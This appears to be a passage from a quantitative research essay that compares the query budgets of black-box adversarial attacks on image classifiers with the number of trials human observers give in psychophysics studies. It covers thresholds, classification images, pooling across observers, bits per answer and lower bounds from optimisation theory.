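The smallest counts come from studies of taste and smell, where each trial is slow. In *Rapid Estimation of Gustatory Sensitivity Thresholds with SIAM and QUEST*, Höchenberger and Ohla (2017) sprayed a solution on the tip of a person's tongue and asked whether the person could taste, for example, something sweet. One method, QUEST, chose each concentration based on all the earlier answers and took 14 trials on average (range 12 to 20) and about 6.5 minutes. A second method, SIAM, took 30 trials, half of them with plain water, and about 9.5 minutes.

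QUEST needed so few answers partly because the researchers had fixed the slope, guess rate and lapse rate of the psychometric function beforehand, so the answers only had to determine the threshold. The total per observer was much larger, at roughly 350 trials, because each of the 42 participants had four tastes tested with both methods on two occasions, for 16 thresholds in all.

In *Estimation of Olfactory Sensitivity Using a Bayesian Adaptive Method*, Höchenberger and Ohla (2019) held three felt-tip pens, one of them scented, under a person's nose and asked which smelled different. The adaptive method, QUEST, estimated only the threshold and stopped after 20 trials of about 30 seconds each, or about ten minutes in total. Of the 72 estimates, 11 were unusable because they fell outside the range of concentrations in the pens.

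Visual tasks run faster, and experimenters usually ask for more answers. In *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations* (Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye, 2022), participants compared the size, tilt or timing of visual stimuli. The experiment estimated, for each participant, the stimulus that looks equal to the reference and the smallest difference the person can notice. QUEST+, an extension of QUEST that can estimate several parameters at once, used 64 trials. A traditional design with stimuli fixed in advance used 180 to 184, and a simple staircase used up to 150. Including 64 practice trials, a participant gave up to 462 answers in 45 minutes to an hour.

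An assumption about the observer can save more trials than a faster procedure. Manning, Dakin and colleagues (2014), in *Averaging, not internal noise, limits the development of coherent motion processing*, asked children and adults whether a cloud of dots was drifting to the left or the right. They wanted to know how precisely each person sees the direction of a single dot, and how many dots the person averages. The usual method measures thresholds at many levels of added randomness and takes several thousand trials. Manning and colleagues assumed that every observer follows the formula

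T² = (σ_int² + σ_ext²) / n,

where T is the threshold, σ_int the observer's internal noise, σ_ext the randomness added to the dots and n the number of dots averaged. Since the formula has only two unknowns, two points on the curve are enough. They measured each with a QUEST track of 75 trials. With a second motion task, two speeds and some easy trials to check attention, each person completed 510 test trials in two sessions of about 25 minutes.

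Researchers also use more trials per threshold when they want to follow how it changes over time. In *Color discrimination repetition distorts color representations* (2024), observers did 220 trials a day for five days, which gave one threshold per day, or five measurements of the same threshold from 1,100 trials.

### Mapping thresholds in several dimensions

A single threshold covers one direction of change from one reference stimulus. A search for adversarial examples has to cover many directions, so it is more comparable to an experiment that maps many thresholds.

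Hong and colleagues used their other 6,000 trials per person to map all the colours of equal brightness that their screen could show. These colours form a plane, so each trial is described by four numbers, two for the reference colour and two for the difference. Testing every combination of ten values of each would take 10,000 trials before any repetition, and each additional number would multiply that by ten. The researchers spread the first 900 trials evenly and chose the remaining 5,100 adaptively, close to where they expected the threshold to lie.

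They then fitted a model in which a colour produces a slightly different impression each time it is seen, and these impressions form a small cloud around the true colour. Two colours are hard to tell apart when their clouds overlap. A set of 150 weights determines the size and orientation of the cloud at every point in the plane, and the fitting procedure penalises abrupt changes in the clouds from one colour to the next. The model gives the percentage of correct answers for any pair of colours in the plane.

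They checked it by comparing its predictions with the 25 thresholds from the traditional trials, which they had kept out of the fit. The correlation averaged 0.84 across observers and ranged from 0.73 to 0.96. So 6,000 trials gave either 25 thresholds or a map of the whole plane. In the 1940s, MacAdam used 25,000 colour adjustments to cover a limited number of reference colours. *Comprehensive Characterization of Color Discrimination Thresholds in Deuteranopes* (2026) applied the new method to two people with a form of colour blindness, who did 7,500 trials each.

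These savings depend on sensitivity changing smoothly from one colour to the next. That is plausible for colour, but a search for adversarial examples is a search for exceptions, such as a rare direction in which a tiny change has a large effect. Hong and colleagues found that their model slightly overestimated the lowest thresholds and underestimated the highest, which is the kind of bias that would hide an unusually sensitive spot.

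### Classification images

A classification image shows which parts of a picture or sound influence a person's answer. To make one, the experimenter adds random noise to a stimulus on each trial, then averages the noise patterns that led to a given response. HopSkipJump estimates the normal to the decision boundary in much the same way.

*Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies* (Lick, Carpinella and colleagues, 2013) lists earlier studies with 390, 640, more than 700, 2,000, 8,000 and 20,000 trials. The number depends partly on how much of the image the experimenter supplies. According to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022), early studies showed pure noise and needed thousands of trials per person, while later ones put the noise on top of a blurred face and needed several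 hundred.

Lick and colleagues tested how few trials would be enough. Thirty-six students saw up to 700 pairs of noisy silhouettes and picked the more female body in each pair. The researchers made images from each student's first 100, 300, 500 and 700 trials and had 369 people rate them online. They concluded that 100 trials were enough for a high-quality image. But the raters mostly judged how male or female a body looked and how clear the image was. People can judge how male or female a body looks from a broad difference in the waist and hips, and the underlying silhouette was the same in every image.

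The Mooney-face study was a harder test of classification images. Mooney faces are black-and-white pictures, without grey, that people recognise as faces although no single feature is clear. Canas-Bajo and Whitney used four of them, upright and upside down. On each trial they showed the same face twice, once with a noise pattern and once with its negative, and the participant chose the more face-like version. Specifying one noise pattern takes 4,092 numbers. Each person did 250 trials per picture on each of two days, so the researchers could check whether the second day's classification image matched the first.

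The match over the whole picture was inflated because both images had the same underlying face. In the black areas of the upright faces, which contain no part of the face, two images from the same person had an average correlation of only about 0.04, compared with about 0.02 for images from different people. Both values were reliably above chance, so the images contained some real information about how people see faces, but an image made from 250 trials was almost entirely noise.

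More trials and a smoothness assumption gave a clearer result in a hearing experiment. *A Psychophysical Imaging Method Evidencing Auditory Cue Extraction during Speech Perception* (Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 16 listeners heard syllables in noise and reported whether each ended in "da" or "ga". Each listener completed 10,000 trials, in 20 sessions of 500 spread over four days. The researchers estimated 4,374 weights per person, one for each small region of time and frequency, and penalised large differences between neighbouring weights. The weight maps of all 16 listeners showed a similar pattern in a region where the two syllables differ.

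The listeners also improved between the first session and the last. Their response times fell from 1.53 to 1.17 seconds, and they could tolerate noise about 2.4 decibels louder relative to the speech. A long search on a person therefore has a target that changes during the search.

The table compares the number of trials in these designs with the number of unknowns they had to determine.

| Experiment | What the trials estimate | Free parameters | Trials per person | Trials per parameter |
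|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste, Höchenberger and Ohla | one threshold | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Smell, Höchenberger and Ohla | one threshold | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Visual comparison, Paire and colleagues | point of equality and smallest noticeable difference | 2 | 64 | 32 |
| Motion, Manning and colleagues | internal noise and number of dots averaged | 2 | 150 | 75 |
| Colour, Hong and colleagues | map of a colour plane | 150 | 6,000 | 40 |
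| Speech, Varnet and colleagues | map of times and frequencies | 4,374 | 10,000 | 2.3 |
| Mooney faces, Canas-Bajo and Whitney | one classification image | 4,092 | 500 | 0.12 |

An attacker can succeed with far fewer answers per dimension than a scientist who wants a full map, because the attacker needs to find only one sufficiently harmful direction. RayS fooled ResNet-50 with an average of 574 queries in a space of 150,528 dimensions, or about 0.004 queries per dimension. The low ratio for Mooney faces therefore does not prove that a search with 500 trials must fail.

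### From trials to hours

The time per answer varies about twentyfold between tasks. A taste trial took about 28 seconds, a smell trial 30, and a trial with an object emerging from noise about 18. The colour task took about 5.3 seconds per trial, including breaks and practice, based on around 12,300 answers from seven observers in 12 sessions of about an hour and a half. The speech task was the fastest, at 1.44 seconds per trial for 10,000 trials in roughly four hours.

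The next table shows how long one person would need to give as many answers as some of the attacks on ResNet-50 used on one picture, at the fast pace of the speech task and the moderate pace of the colour task. The conversion treats a human answer as equal to a classifier's label, which makes the search look easier than it would be, because people answer less consistently.

| Answers | Attack that used this many | At 1.44 seconds | At 5.3 seconds |
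|---|---|---|---|
| 574 | RayS, average per success | 14 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 5,000 | HopSkipJump, second-smallest budget quoted above | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| 20,000 | HopSkipJump, largest budget quoted above | 8 hours | 29 hours |
| 71,100 | OPT, at its first stopping point | 28 hours | 105 hours |
| 1,200,000 | Boundary Attack, run until it converged | 480 hours | 1,770 hours |

At the slower pace, an observer would need 70 sessions of an hour and a half to give OPT's 71,100 answers. The Boundary Attack's 1.2 million answers would take nearly 1,200 sessions, or more than four years at one session every working day. RayS's average number of answers would fit into a single session.

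The human-scale budget is typical, but committed observers can exceed it. The participants in the colour and speech studies each gave 10,000 answers or more. Such studies have few participants, though, and most researchers ask for far fewer answers. In *Synthesis and perceptual scaling of high-resolution naturalistic images using Stable Diffusion* (2025), each person made 288 judgments in the main task. Schedules also limit how much data researchers can collect. *The relative contribution of color and material in object selection* used QUEST+ with a seven-parameter model and blocks of 270 trials, and settled on 12 observers partly so that data collection would fit into six to eight weeks.

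### Pooling answers from many people

Online studies remove the shortage of answers if one pools answers from different people. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million judgments from 12,340 people, about 380 each. The total is almost four times the number of queries the Boundary Attack needed to converge on one picture.

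*Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (Roads and Love, 2020) collected 384,277 trials from 5,572 people. On each trial, participants saw nine photographs and picked the two most similar to the one in the centre. The median trial took 8.3 seconds. Sessions of 50 trials were planned to last ten minutes and paid about $8 an hour, so wages for all the trials would come to roughly $10,000. The trials were spread over 50,000 photographs, so each was in the centre fewer than eight times on average.

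Pooling also suits some kinds of search. Roads and Love worked in rounds. They used the answers so far to choose about 3,300 informative trials, divided them among 72 sessions, and updated their model when the answers came in. HopSkipJump could run in a similar way. The probes within one iteration do not depend on each other's answers, so a hundred people could answer a hundred probes at the same time.

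How well pooled answers describe a single observer depends on how similar the observers are. Suppose that in a threshold experiment person i has the hidden function h_i = h + d_i, where h is the average over people and d_i is a personal shift. If the shifts are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the pooled proportion of correct answers is Φ(h/√2). At a stimulus with h = 2, a typical person answers correctly Φ(2) = 98% of the time, but the pooled proportion is only 92%. The pooled curve is therefore flatter than any single observer's, though its midpoint still matches the average person's.

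Individual differences do more harm when people are sensitive to different patterns. Let g_i be the gradient of person i's hidden function at a given picture, and split it into a shared part g and a private part e_i at right angles to it:

g_i = g + e_i.

If the private parts of g_i vary at random from person to person, averaging over many people cancels them and leaves g. Let ρ be the fraction of the squared length of g_i that belongs to g. For small changes, a step along g raises h_i by only √ρ times as much as an equally long step in the best direction for that person. To have the same effect, the perturbation must be 1/√ρ times as large in the l2 norm. This factor is 1.3 for ρ = 0.6, which may still keep the perturbation within its bound, and 5 for ρ = 0.04.

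Studies of faces show that the shared part of people's judgments can be anywhere in this range. Albohn and colleagues had 99 people rate 120 faces. Judgments shared across raters explained about 60% of the reliable variation in ratings of masculinity and femininity, but less than 4% for trustworthiness. These percentages describe ratings of whole faces, so they aren't direct estimates of ρ, but they show that people can agree much more on one question than on another about the same faces. For a question like trustworthiness, the group average may match hardly anyone's own view.

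Some disagreement between observers arises because people use rating scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. *Material fictions* (2026) avoids this by showing three pictures and asking which of two is more like the third. The answers can be combined across people without matching up their personal scales. Small studies also rely on this. *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations* divided all 14,190 possible triplets of 45 objects into groups of 330 and gave each participant a different group. Comparison tasks don't remove disagreement about which pictures are alike.

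Hebart and colleagues showed participants three objects and asked them to choose the odd one out, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They estimated that even a perfect model of the shared judgments could predict only about 68% of individual choices, because people disagree with one another and with themselves. When the same person saw the same triplet again, the answers matched about 86% of the time. This second figure is probably too high, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 trials later and people may have remembered their answer. Still, the gap suggests that a good part of the apparent noise in the pooled data comes from stable differences between people.

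Increasing the dataset from 1.46 million to 4.70 million judgments did not close the gap. The model's accuracy stayed at about 64%, although the model did separate finer categories, such as desserts from food in general. Pooling more answers can show more precisely what people have in common, but it can't show how a particular person differs from the rest.

Pooling may also work better in some parts of the stimulus space than in others. In the colour study, the eight observers were most alike for colours near grey and differed more for colours farther away. In some regions, they even differed in which direction of change was hardest to see.

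The third premise, that answers from different people cannot be added up, is therefore too strong as a general rule. An attacker can add them up when looking for a perturbation that affects people in general and relies on a weakness most of them share, but not if each person's weaknesses are largely their own. Agreement about ordinary pictures doesn't show whether people share weaknesses. Nearly everyone calls a photograph of bananas "banana", but the same faint pattern might make one person more likely to answer "crocodile" and have no effect on the next.

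## How much one answer tells the searcher

A thousand trials with a human observer and a thousand queries to a classifier don't advance a search equally far, because progress also depends on how often the answers are right and how many dimensions the search has. With a human observer, adding dimensions also brings the answers closer to guesses, because a typical change then has less effect on what the observer perceives.

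### Bits per answer

Information theory measures an answer by how far it narrows down the possibilities, and one bit cuts them in half. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and the observer gives the right one with probability p. The answer then carries

1 − H(p) bits, with H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

If an answer is correct with probability p, the binary entropy H(p) is the uncertainty that remains after it, and the answer carries 1 − H(p) bits. An exact hard label (p = 1) carries one bit, and a pure guess carries none. At 75% correct, a common threshold level, H(p) is 0.81, so an answer carries 0.19 bits. A searcher needs at least 5.3 such answers to learn as much as from one exact label.

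When an observer's probability p of answering correctly is close to 0.5, each answer carries about 2.9(p − 0.5)² bits. Halving the observer's advantage over guessing therefore cuts the information per answer to a quarter.

A classifier's label can also carry less than one bit. If 95% of an attacker's altered pictures still come back as "banana", the attacker could have predicted most of the labels, so each label carries only 0.29 bits on average. Attacks that start their probes on the decision boundary avoid this loss, because about half of the probes fall on each side.

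### What it costs to repeat a question

An experimenter can ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. If each answer is correct with probability p = 0.75, the majority has a 7.1% chance of being wrong after seven trials and a 4.9% chance after nine.

| Chance that one answer is right | Bits per answer | Answers per bit | Trials for a majority that is wrong at most 5% of the time |
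|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 0.029 | 34 | 67 |
| 0.55 | 0.0072 | 138 | about 270 |

The number of trials grows with the inverse square of the advantage over guessing. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) cites an adaptive rule with the same growth that repeats the question until the answer is clear enough and doesn't require the experimenter to know p beforehand.

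An error rate of 5% per question is still too high for a long chain of questions. HopSkipJump's binary search takes 26 steps, and if each step is right 95% of the time, all 26 are right only 26% of the time. To get the whole chain right with 95% probability at p = 0.75, an experimenter would have to repeat each step 29 times, for 754 trials in all. Locating a single point on the boundary would then take most of a typical observer's answers. The calculation also overestimates the observer's accuracy, because p falls from 0.75 towards 0.5 as the search closes in on the boundary.

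Voting also wastes information, since nine answers at p = 0.75 carry up to 1.7 bits in total but their majority carries only 0.72. A searcher does better by asking nine different questions and averaging the results, as attacks on classifiers do when they estimate the direction of the boundary.

### One-bit probes at a flat boundary

Suppose a searcher has a picture exactly on the decision boundary, and the boundary is flat nearby. Let w be the boundary's normal, with length 1 and pointing into the region of wrong answers. As in HopSkipJump, the searcher probes n random directions u_i and records y_i = +1 for a wrong answer and y_i = −1 for a right one. A simple estimate of the normal is the average

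v = (1/n) Σ y_i u_i.

Let each u_i consist of d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, where d is the search dimension. Each u_i is the sum of a part along w and a part perpendicular to w.

1. The part along w is a single random number, and y_i is its sign. Multiplying the two gives the number's absolute value, which averages √(2/π), or about 0.80. This part of the estimate does not shrink as n grows.
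2. The other d − 1 numbers have nothing to do with y_i, so they average out towards zero. After n probes their combined length is about √(d/n).

The quality of the estimate is its cosine with w, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and near 0 for a useless one. From the two lengths it follows that

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + πd/(2n)),

and when n is far below d this is about √(2n/(πd)). Plan, Vershynin and Yudovina (2014), in *High-dimensional estimation with geometric constraints*, derive the exact mean and error of this average, and conclude that it becomes accurate once the number of answers is on the order of the number of dimensions.

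With 1,000 probes and all 150,528 pixel values free to vary, the useful part has length 0.80 and the useless part 12.3, so the cosine is about 0.065. With 972 dimensions, the useless part shrinks to 0.99 and the cosine rises to 0.63. The figure of 972 comes from *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2020), whose attack searches over 18 by 18 coefficients for each of three colours.

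A searcher can do somewhat better by choosing probes at right angles to one another, so that no two of them overlap. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, prove that the expected cosine is then

√n · Γ(d/2) / (Γ((d + 1)/2) · √π),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large d this is again about √(2n/(πd)), but it holds all the way up to n = d, so 972 probes in 972 dimensions give 0.80. With 1,000 probes among 150,528 dimensions, random directions hardly overlap anyway and the gain vanishes.

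*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) attributes the large errors in estimated normals to using far fewer queries than there are dimensions, even in a search space of reduced dimension. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still averages random probes weighted by +1 or −1, but draws them in the compressed space of a network that turns short codes into pictures.

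The information in the answers limits what a cleverer method could achieve. There are 2^1,000 possible sequences of 1,000 yes/no answers, so the searcher can end up with at most that many different estimates. If nothing is known about the normal beforehand, and the possible estimates are spread as well as possible over all directions, the best estimate after n answers in d dimensions has a cosine of about √(1 − 2^(−2n/d)) with the true normal. For 1,000 answers, this limit is 0.87 in 972 dimensions and 0.096 in 150,528. Simple averaging reaches about two thirds of the limit in both cases.

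To cross a flat boundary, a step along the estimate must be 1/cosine times as long as the shortest step that crosses it. A cosine of 0.065 therefore makes the perturbation 15 times as long as necessary, and a cosine of 0.63 makes it 1.6 times as long. These lengths are in the l2 norm, but the same factor applies under an l-infinity bound if the entries of the normal are roughly Gaussian.

When answers are exact, a searcher who wants a very precise normal does better to choose each probe based on the earlier answers. Scheinberg and Xiong's method works in one plane at a time, bisecting the circle of directions until it finds one that runs along the boundary. In d dimensions, the normal is the only direction at right angles to all d − 1 directions found this way. For 972 dimensions, their formula guarantees a cosine of 0.995 with 13,595 comparisons, where averaging would need about 151,500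 probes. For a cosine of only 0.5, the guarantee takes 10,682 comparisons and averaging about 510 probes. An attacker with a human-scale budget has enough queries only for a rough estimate, so the simple average suits them better. The bisection also converges on directions along the boundary, where a human observer's answers are least reliable.

### Search dimension as a quantity

Restricting the search to 972 dimensions raises the cosine from 0.065 to 0.63, but the higher figure applies only to the part of the normal that lies within those dimensions. The searcher learns nothing about the rest. If S is the share of the normal's squared length that lies inside the search space, the cosine with the full normal is 0.63√S.

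If the search were restricted to 972 random directions, they would contain about 972/150,528, or 0.65%, of the normal's squared length (S). The cosine with the full normal would be 0.05, slightly lower than without the restriction. The restriction raises the cosine once S exceeds about 1.1%. If S is 10%, the cosine is 0.20, three times what an unrestricted search achieves with the same 1,000 answers.

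Searching fewer dimensions helps only if the searcher has good reason to expect sensitivity in the chosen directions. A poor choice would exclude the most harmful directions from the start.

### Noise at the boundary

The effect of wrong answers depends on where they occur. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) covers the simple case where each answer flips with a constant probability η. The useful part of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − 2η. When η = 0.25, this halves it, so the searcher needs four times as many probes to reach the same cosine in any dimension.

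In 972 dimensions, averaging 1,000 different probes with that error rate gives a cosine of 0.38. Repeating 111 probes nine times each and taking the majority answer for each uses about the same number of trials but gives only 0.24.

People err in a less convenient way. They answer obvious questions almost perfectly and are close to guessing when a stimulus lies near their boundary, and all of these probes start on the boundary. To put this into the formula, measure the hidden function h so that a step of length s straight along the normal raises it by s, and let σ be the standard deviation of the observer's noise in the same units. A probe of length r in a random direction u, where u now has length 1, gets the answer "wrong class" with probability

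Φ(r(w·u)/σ).

A random direction in d dimensions has a component of only about 1/√d along the normal. The probe therefore moves h by about r/√d, although its full length is r. The approach of Plan and colleagues covers this kind of noise too, and it leads to

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + (πd/(2n)) · (1 + σ²d/r²)).

Without noise, the last bracket is 1 and the required number of trials grows in proportion to d. When σ²d/r² is much larger than 1, the required number grows as d².

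An observer would almost never miss a probe ten times as long as the noise (r = 10σ) if it pointed straight along the normal. If the probe points in a random direction, it typically moves h by 0.32σ in 972 dimensions, and 60% of the answers are right. In 150,528 dimensions, it typically moves h by 0.026σ, and 50.8% are right. The table gives the resulting cosines, with the noise measured along the best direction inside each search space.

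| Search dimension | Cosine after 1,000 exact answers | Cosine after 1,000 noisy answers | Exact answers for a cosine of 0.5 | Noisy answers for a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 972 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 510 | 5,500 |
| 150,528 | 0.065 | 0.0017 | 79,000 | 119 million |

At the paces of the tasks in the previous section, 5,500 answers take between two and eight hours, which a committed observer could manage. Giving 119 million answers would take more than five years without a break, even at the fastest of those paces.

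After 1,000 noisy answers, the estimated direction has an average cosine of 0.0017 with the normal to the boundary. A random direction in 150,528 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.0026 with the normal, positive or negative. The average advantage is therefore smaller than this chance variation, and about one time in four the estimate points away from the boundary it is supposed to cross.

Noise also makes a good choice of search space more valuable, so the choice matters more in a search on people than in an attack on a classifier. Suppose again that 972 directions hold a tenth of the normal's squared length, and that r is ten times the noise measured along the full normal. Restricting the search to those directions then raises the cosine with the full normal from 0.0017 to 0.026, a fifteenfold gain, compared with a threefold gain when answers are exact.

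These figures all assume that the searcher starts exactly on the boundary, which would itself take many trials to find. They also assume that the observer's errors are independent, with no lapses, bias toward one answer or learning. Finally, they assume that the boundary is flat over the length of a probe and that the probe has a fixed l2 length. If the experimenter instead fixes the l-infinity size and changes every number by the same amount, r grows with √d, so σ²d/r² stays constant and the number of trials grows only in proportion to d.

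Longer probes would overcome the noise, but curvature limits their length. Scheinberg and Xiong show that if a ball of radius R fits against the boundary on each side, an answer to a probe of length r reliably indicates the direction only when the probe's component along the normal exceeds r/(2R). A typical component is 1/√d, so r must be below about 2R/√d. To rise above the noise, r must exceed about σ√d. A probe can meet both conditions only if R is larger than about σd/2, which is 486 times the noise for 972 dimensions and 75,000 times the noise for 150,528. Nobody has measured the curvature of a human decision boundary in picture space, so whether a suitable probe length exists is unknown.

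### What theorems on optimisation add

The calculation so far covers one method at one point on the boundary. Theorems about optimisation cover whole searches, and some cover every possible method. In these theorems, the searcher minimises an unknown function f, which could be the distance to the decision boundary or how little a picture looks like a crocodile. The searcher can ask which of two pictures has the lower value. Sign-OPT gets this comparison from a single query, and an experimenter could get it by asking a person which of two pictures looks more like a crocodile.

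Exact comparisons are almost as useful as scores. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, study convex functions, which curve upwards like a bowl, with a limit L on how fast the slope may change. The difficulty depends on A = LR²/ε, where R here is the largest possible distance from the starting point to the minimum and ε is the error the searcher will accept. With exact function values, the best known methods need on the order of d√A evaluations. Richtárik and Mahran's method needs the same number of comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. For A between 32 and d², no method can do substantially better.

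The result still holds when some answers are wrong, as long as each answer is right with at least some fixed probability above one half, because the searcher can repeat a question and take the majority answer. People do not meet this condition near the minimum, because their choice between two pictures approaches a coin toss as the pictures become nearly equal in value.

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, include that case. In their model a comparison of x and y is right with probability at least

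1/2 + min{δ_0, μ|f(y) − f(x)|^(κ − 1)}.

With κ = 1, the reliability is constant. With κ = 2, its excess over 1/2 shrinks in proportion to the difference between the two values, as happens when normally distributed noise disturbs each value. Psychologists have long used this model, Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, for human choices between pairs. Jamieson and colleagues say their work can be used with human subjects, for example in fitting glasses or a hearing aid, where the specialist changes a setting and asks whether it is better or worse.

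Lower bounds have been proved for the error that remains after any method makes T comparisons on strongly convex functions, when T is large. Strongly convex functions curve upwards by at least a certain amount everywhere.

- With constant reliability, the bound falls exponentially in T/d, so every further batch of about d comparisons can cut the error by a constant factor.
- With κ = 2, the bound falls only as √(d/T), so halving it takes four times as many trials.

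Jamieson and colleagues' algorithm picks one coordinate at random and searches along it for the lowest point, repeating each comparison until it can trust the result. For κ = 2, its error falls as d√(d/T), up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound's dependence on T, but the dependence on d is much worse. To reach a fixed error, the lower bound requires a number of trials proportional to d, while the algorithm needs one proportional to d³.

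Jamieson and colleagues also found that the error falls at the same rate in T when the searcher sees noisy function values instead of noisy comparisons. This result is relevant to the premise that a person's answer gives no more information than a label. An observer who rates how much a picture looks like a crocodile provides a noisy value. Such ratings could reduce the number of trials by a constant factor, but they don't change how fast the error falls with more trials.

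Richtárik and Mahran point out that the lower bound covers only searches confined to a limited region, and that in the proof this region shrinks as T grows. Pixel values in pictures also have a limited range, but that range doesn't shrink during an experiment.

Shamir (2013), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, narrows the gap between d and d³ for noisy function values. For functions that are strongly convex and smooth, the best achievable error is proportional to √(d²/T), so the number of queries has to grow at least with the square of the dimension. For quadratic functions the best achievable error is proportional to d²/T, which falls faster with T but involves the same d². Shamir proves that for every search strategy there is a quadratic function on which the expected error is at least

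0.01 · min{1, d²/T}.

This holds even if the searcher may query anywhere. For 972 dimensions d² is about 945,000, and for 150,528 it is about 23 billion.

The bound's constant is only 0.01, while the starting guess in Shamir's construction has an error of up to 0.5, so the theorem doesn't rule out removing most of that error with fewer than d² queries. The noise is also severe, with a standard deviation of at least 1, while the lowest point is at most 0.5 below the start. Shamir adds that linear functions often need a number of queries proportional only to d. The flat boundary above is a linear case that shows how the difference can arise. The number of trials grows as d² with probes of fixed l2 length, but as d with probes of fixed l-infinity size.

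### A lower bound on attack queries

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) defines query complexity for attacks on classifiers, whereas the optimisation theorems are not specific to classifiers. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows everything except the classifier's training examples and any random choices made during training. After q yes/no queries, the attacker must commit to a rule that assigns a perturbation to every possible picture. The query complexity is the smallest q at which some attacker causes at least half of the errors that a white-box attacker could cause, with 99% probability over the training examples.

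The lower bound comes from counting, much like the limit on the cosine above. After q yes/no answers, the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Let s be the largest share of possible classifiers on which any single rule works. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, where κ is now the permitted chance of failure, the attacker needs

q ≥ log2((1 − κ)/s).

If no rule works on more than one classifier in a million and κ is 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. If the answers are right only 75% of the time, each carries 0.19 bits, so by the same counting the minimum rises roughly fivefold, to about 100.

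The bound is high when training can produce many different decision boundaries. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke construct a two-dimensional task in which the number of queries needed to attack such a classifier grows in proportion to the number of training examples. Attacking a straight-line classifier on the same task would take only a handful of queries, since two binary searches locate the line.

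They also study a d-dimensional task in which a simple neural network has to tell points on a small sphere from points on a larger one around it. For a simplified version of the network's errors, they prove that the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to d. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack, and argue that about d² queries should be enough, because the network's boundary is an ellipsoid that can be described by d² numbers.

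Neither result is about photographs or modern classifiers, and a person has no known training algorithm from which to calculate s. The definition also requires more than the attacks discussed so far, because Głuch and Urbanke's attacker needs a rule that works across pictures. HopSkipJump needs only one perturbation for one picture and may query that picture throughout.

### Why an early success remains possible

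A lower bound of this kind means that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries, but a particular search may still succeed. For each strategy, Shamir gives one difficult function, and the attacker's image may be much easier. The attacker also needs only one perturbation within the permitted size that crosses the boundary, not the minimum or the full normal.

The closer the boundary is, the less precisely a perturbation has to point toward it. If the nearest point of a flat boundary lies at a fraction c of the l2 bound, a full-length perturbation crosses the boundary when its cosine with the normal exceeds c. In d = 150,528 dimensions, a random direction meets this condition with probability Φ(−c√d).

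| Distance to the boundary, as a fraction of the l2 bound | Chance that one random direction succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/200 | 2.6% | practically certain |
| 1/100 | 1 in 19,000 | 5% |
| 1/50 | about 4 in 10^15 | practically none |

The chance that a random search succeeds therefore drops sharply as the boundary gets farther away. Crossing a boundary at 1/200 of the bound takes about 38 random attempts on average, but one four times as far away is out of reach of any random search. With 1,000 exact answers, the averaging method reaches a cosine of 0.065 and can cross a boundary at up to about 1/15 of the bound. With noisy answers and r = 10σ, the same method is barely better than random search.

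These formulas give a rough check on RayS's success on ResNet-50. Carlini and Wagner's average l2 distance of 1.94 is about a tenth of the l2 size that RayS's l-infinity bound allows. Random probes at a flat boundary would need about 2,400 exact answers to estimate the normal with a cosine of 0.1 to the true one, while RayS averaged 574 queries for the whole attack. RayS needs fewer queries than this estimate because it changes pixels in blocks, and convolutional networks are more sensitive to such changes.

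A query count also doesn't reflect what the searcher knew beforehand. Square Attack starts with stripes, which are a good first guess against convolutional networks. A searcher who had an equally good first guess for people could succeed within a few trials, and none of the theorems above rules this out.

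## What adaptive staircases save, and what they cannot

The searcher in the calculations above drew random probes and averaged the answers. Psychophysicists usually choose each stimulus based on earlier answers, and some measure a threshold this way in 14 or 20 trials. Adaptive methods are therefore an obvious way to try to reduce an attack's queries to a number that a human observer could answer.

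### The one-up two-down rule

*Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) describes a family of simple staircases that includes the widely used one-up two-down rule. Under this rule, the experimenter makes the next stimulus one step stronger after a wrong answer and one step weaker after two right answers in a row. After a single right answer, the strength stays the same.

Let p be the probability of a right answer at the current strength. The strength goes down after two right answers in a row, which has probability p². It goes up after a wrong answer, or after a right answer followed by a wrong one, with total probability (1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 1 − p². These probabilities are equal when p² = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.707. The next move is downward with a probability of 81% if the observer is right 90% of the time, but only 25% if the observer is guessing between two alternatives.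 The strength therefore drifts towards the level that gives 70.7% correct, wherever it starts.

Tan and Pizlo work out the same balance for other rules in their lecture slides. If a downward step requires four right answers in a row, p⁴ = 0.5 and the staircase settles at 84.1% correct. Under the simplest rule, the staircase moves after every answer and settles at 50%.

Manning and colleagues used the one-up two-down rule in their experiment on moving dots. The slower pattern moved at 1.5 degrees per second, and for adults the faster one started at 2.26. Each step changed the faster speed by 20% until the staircase first reversed direction, by 10% until the second reversal, and by 5% after that. The run below is invented but follows these settings.

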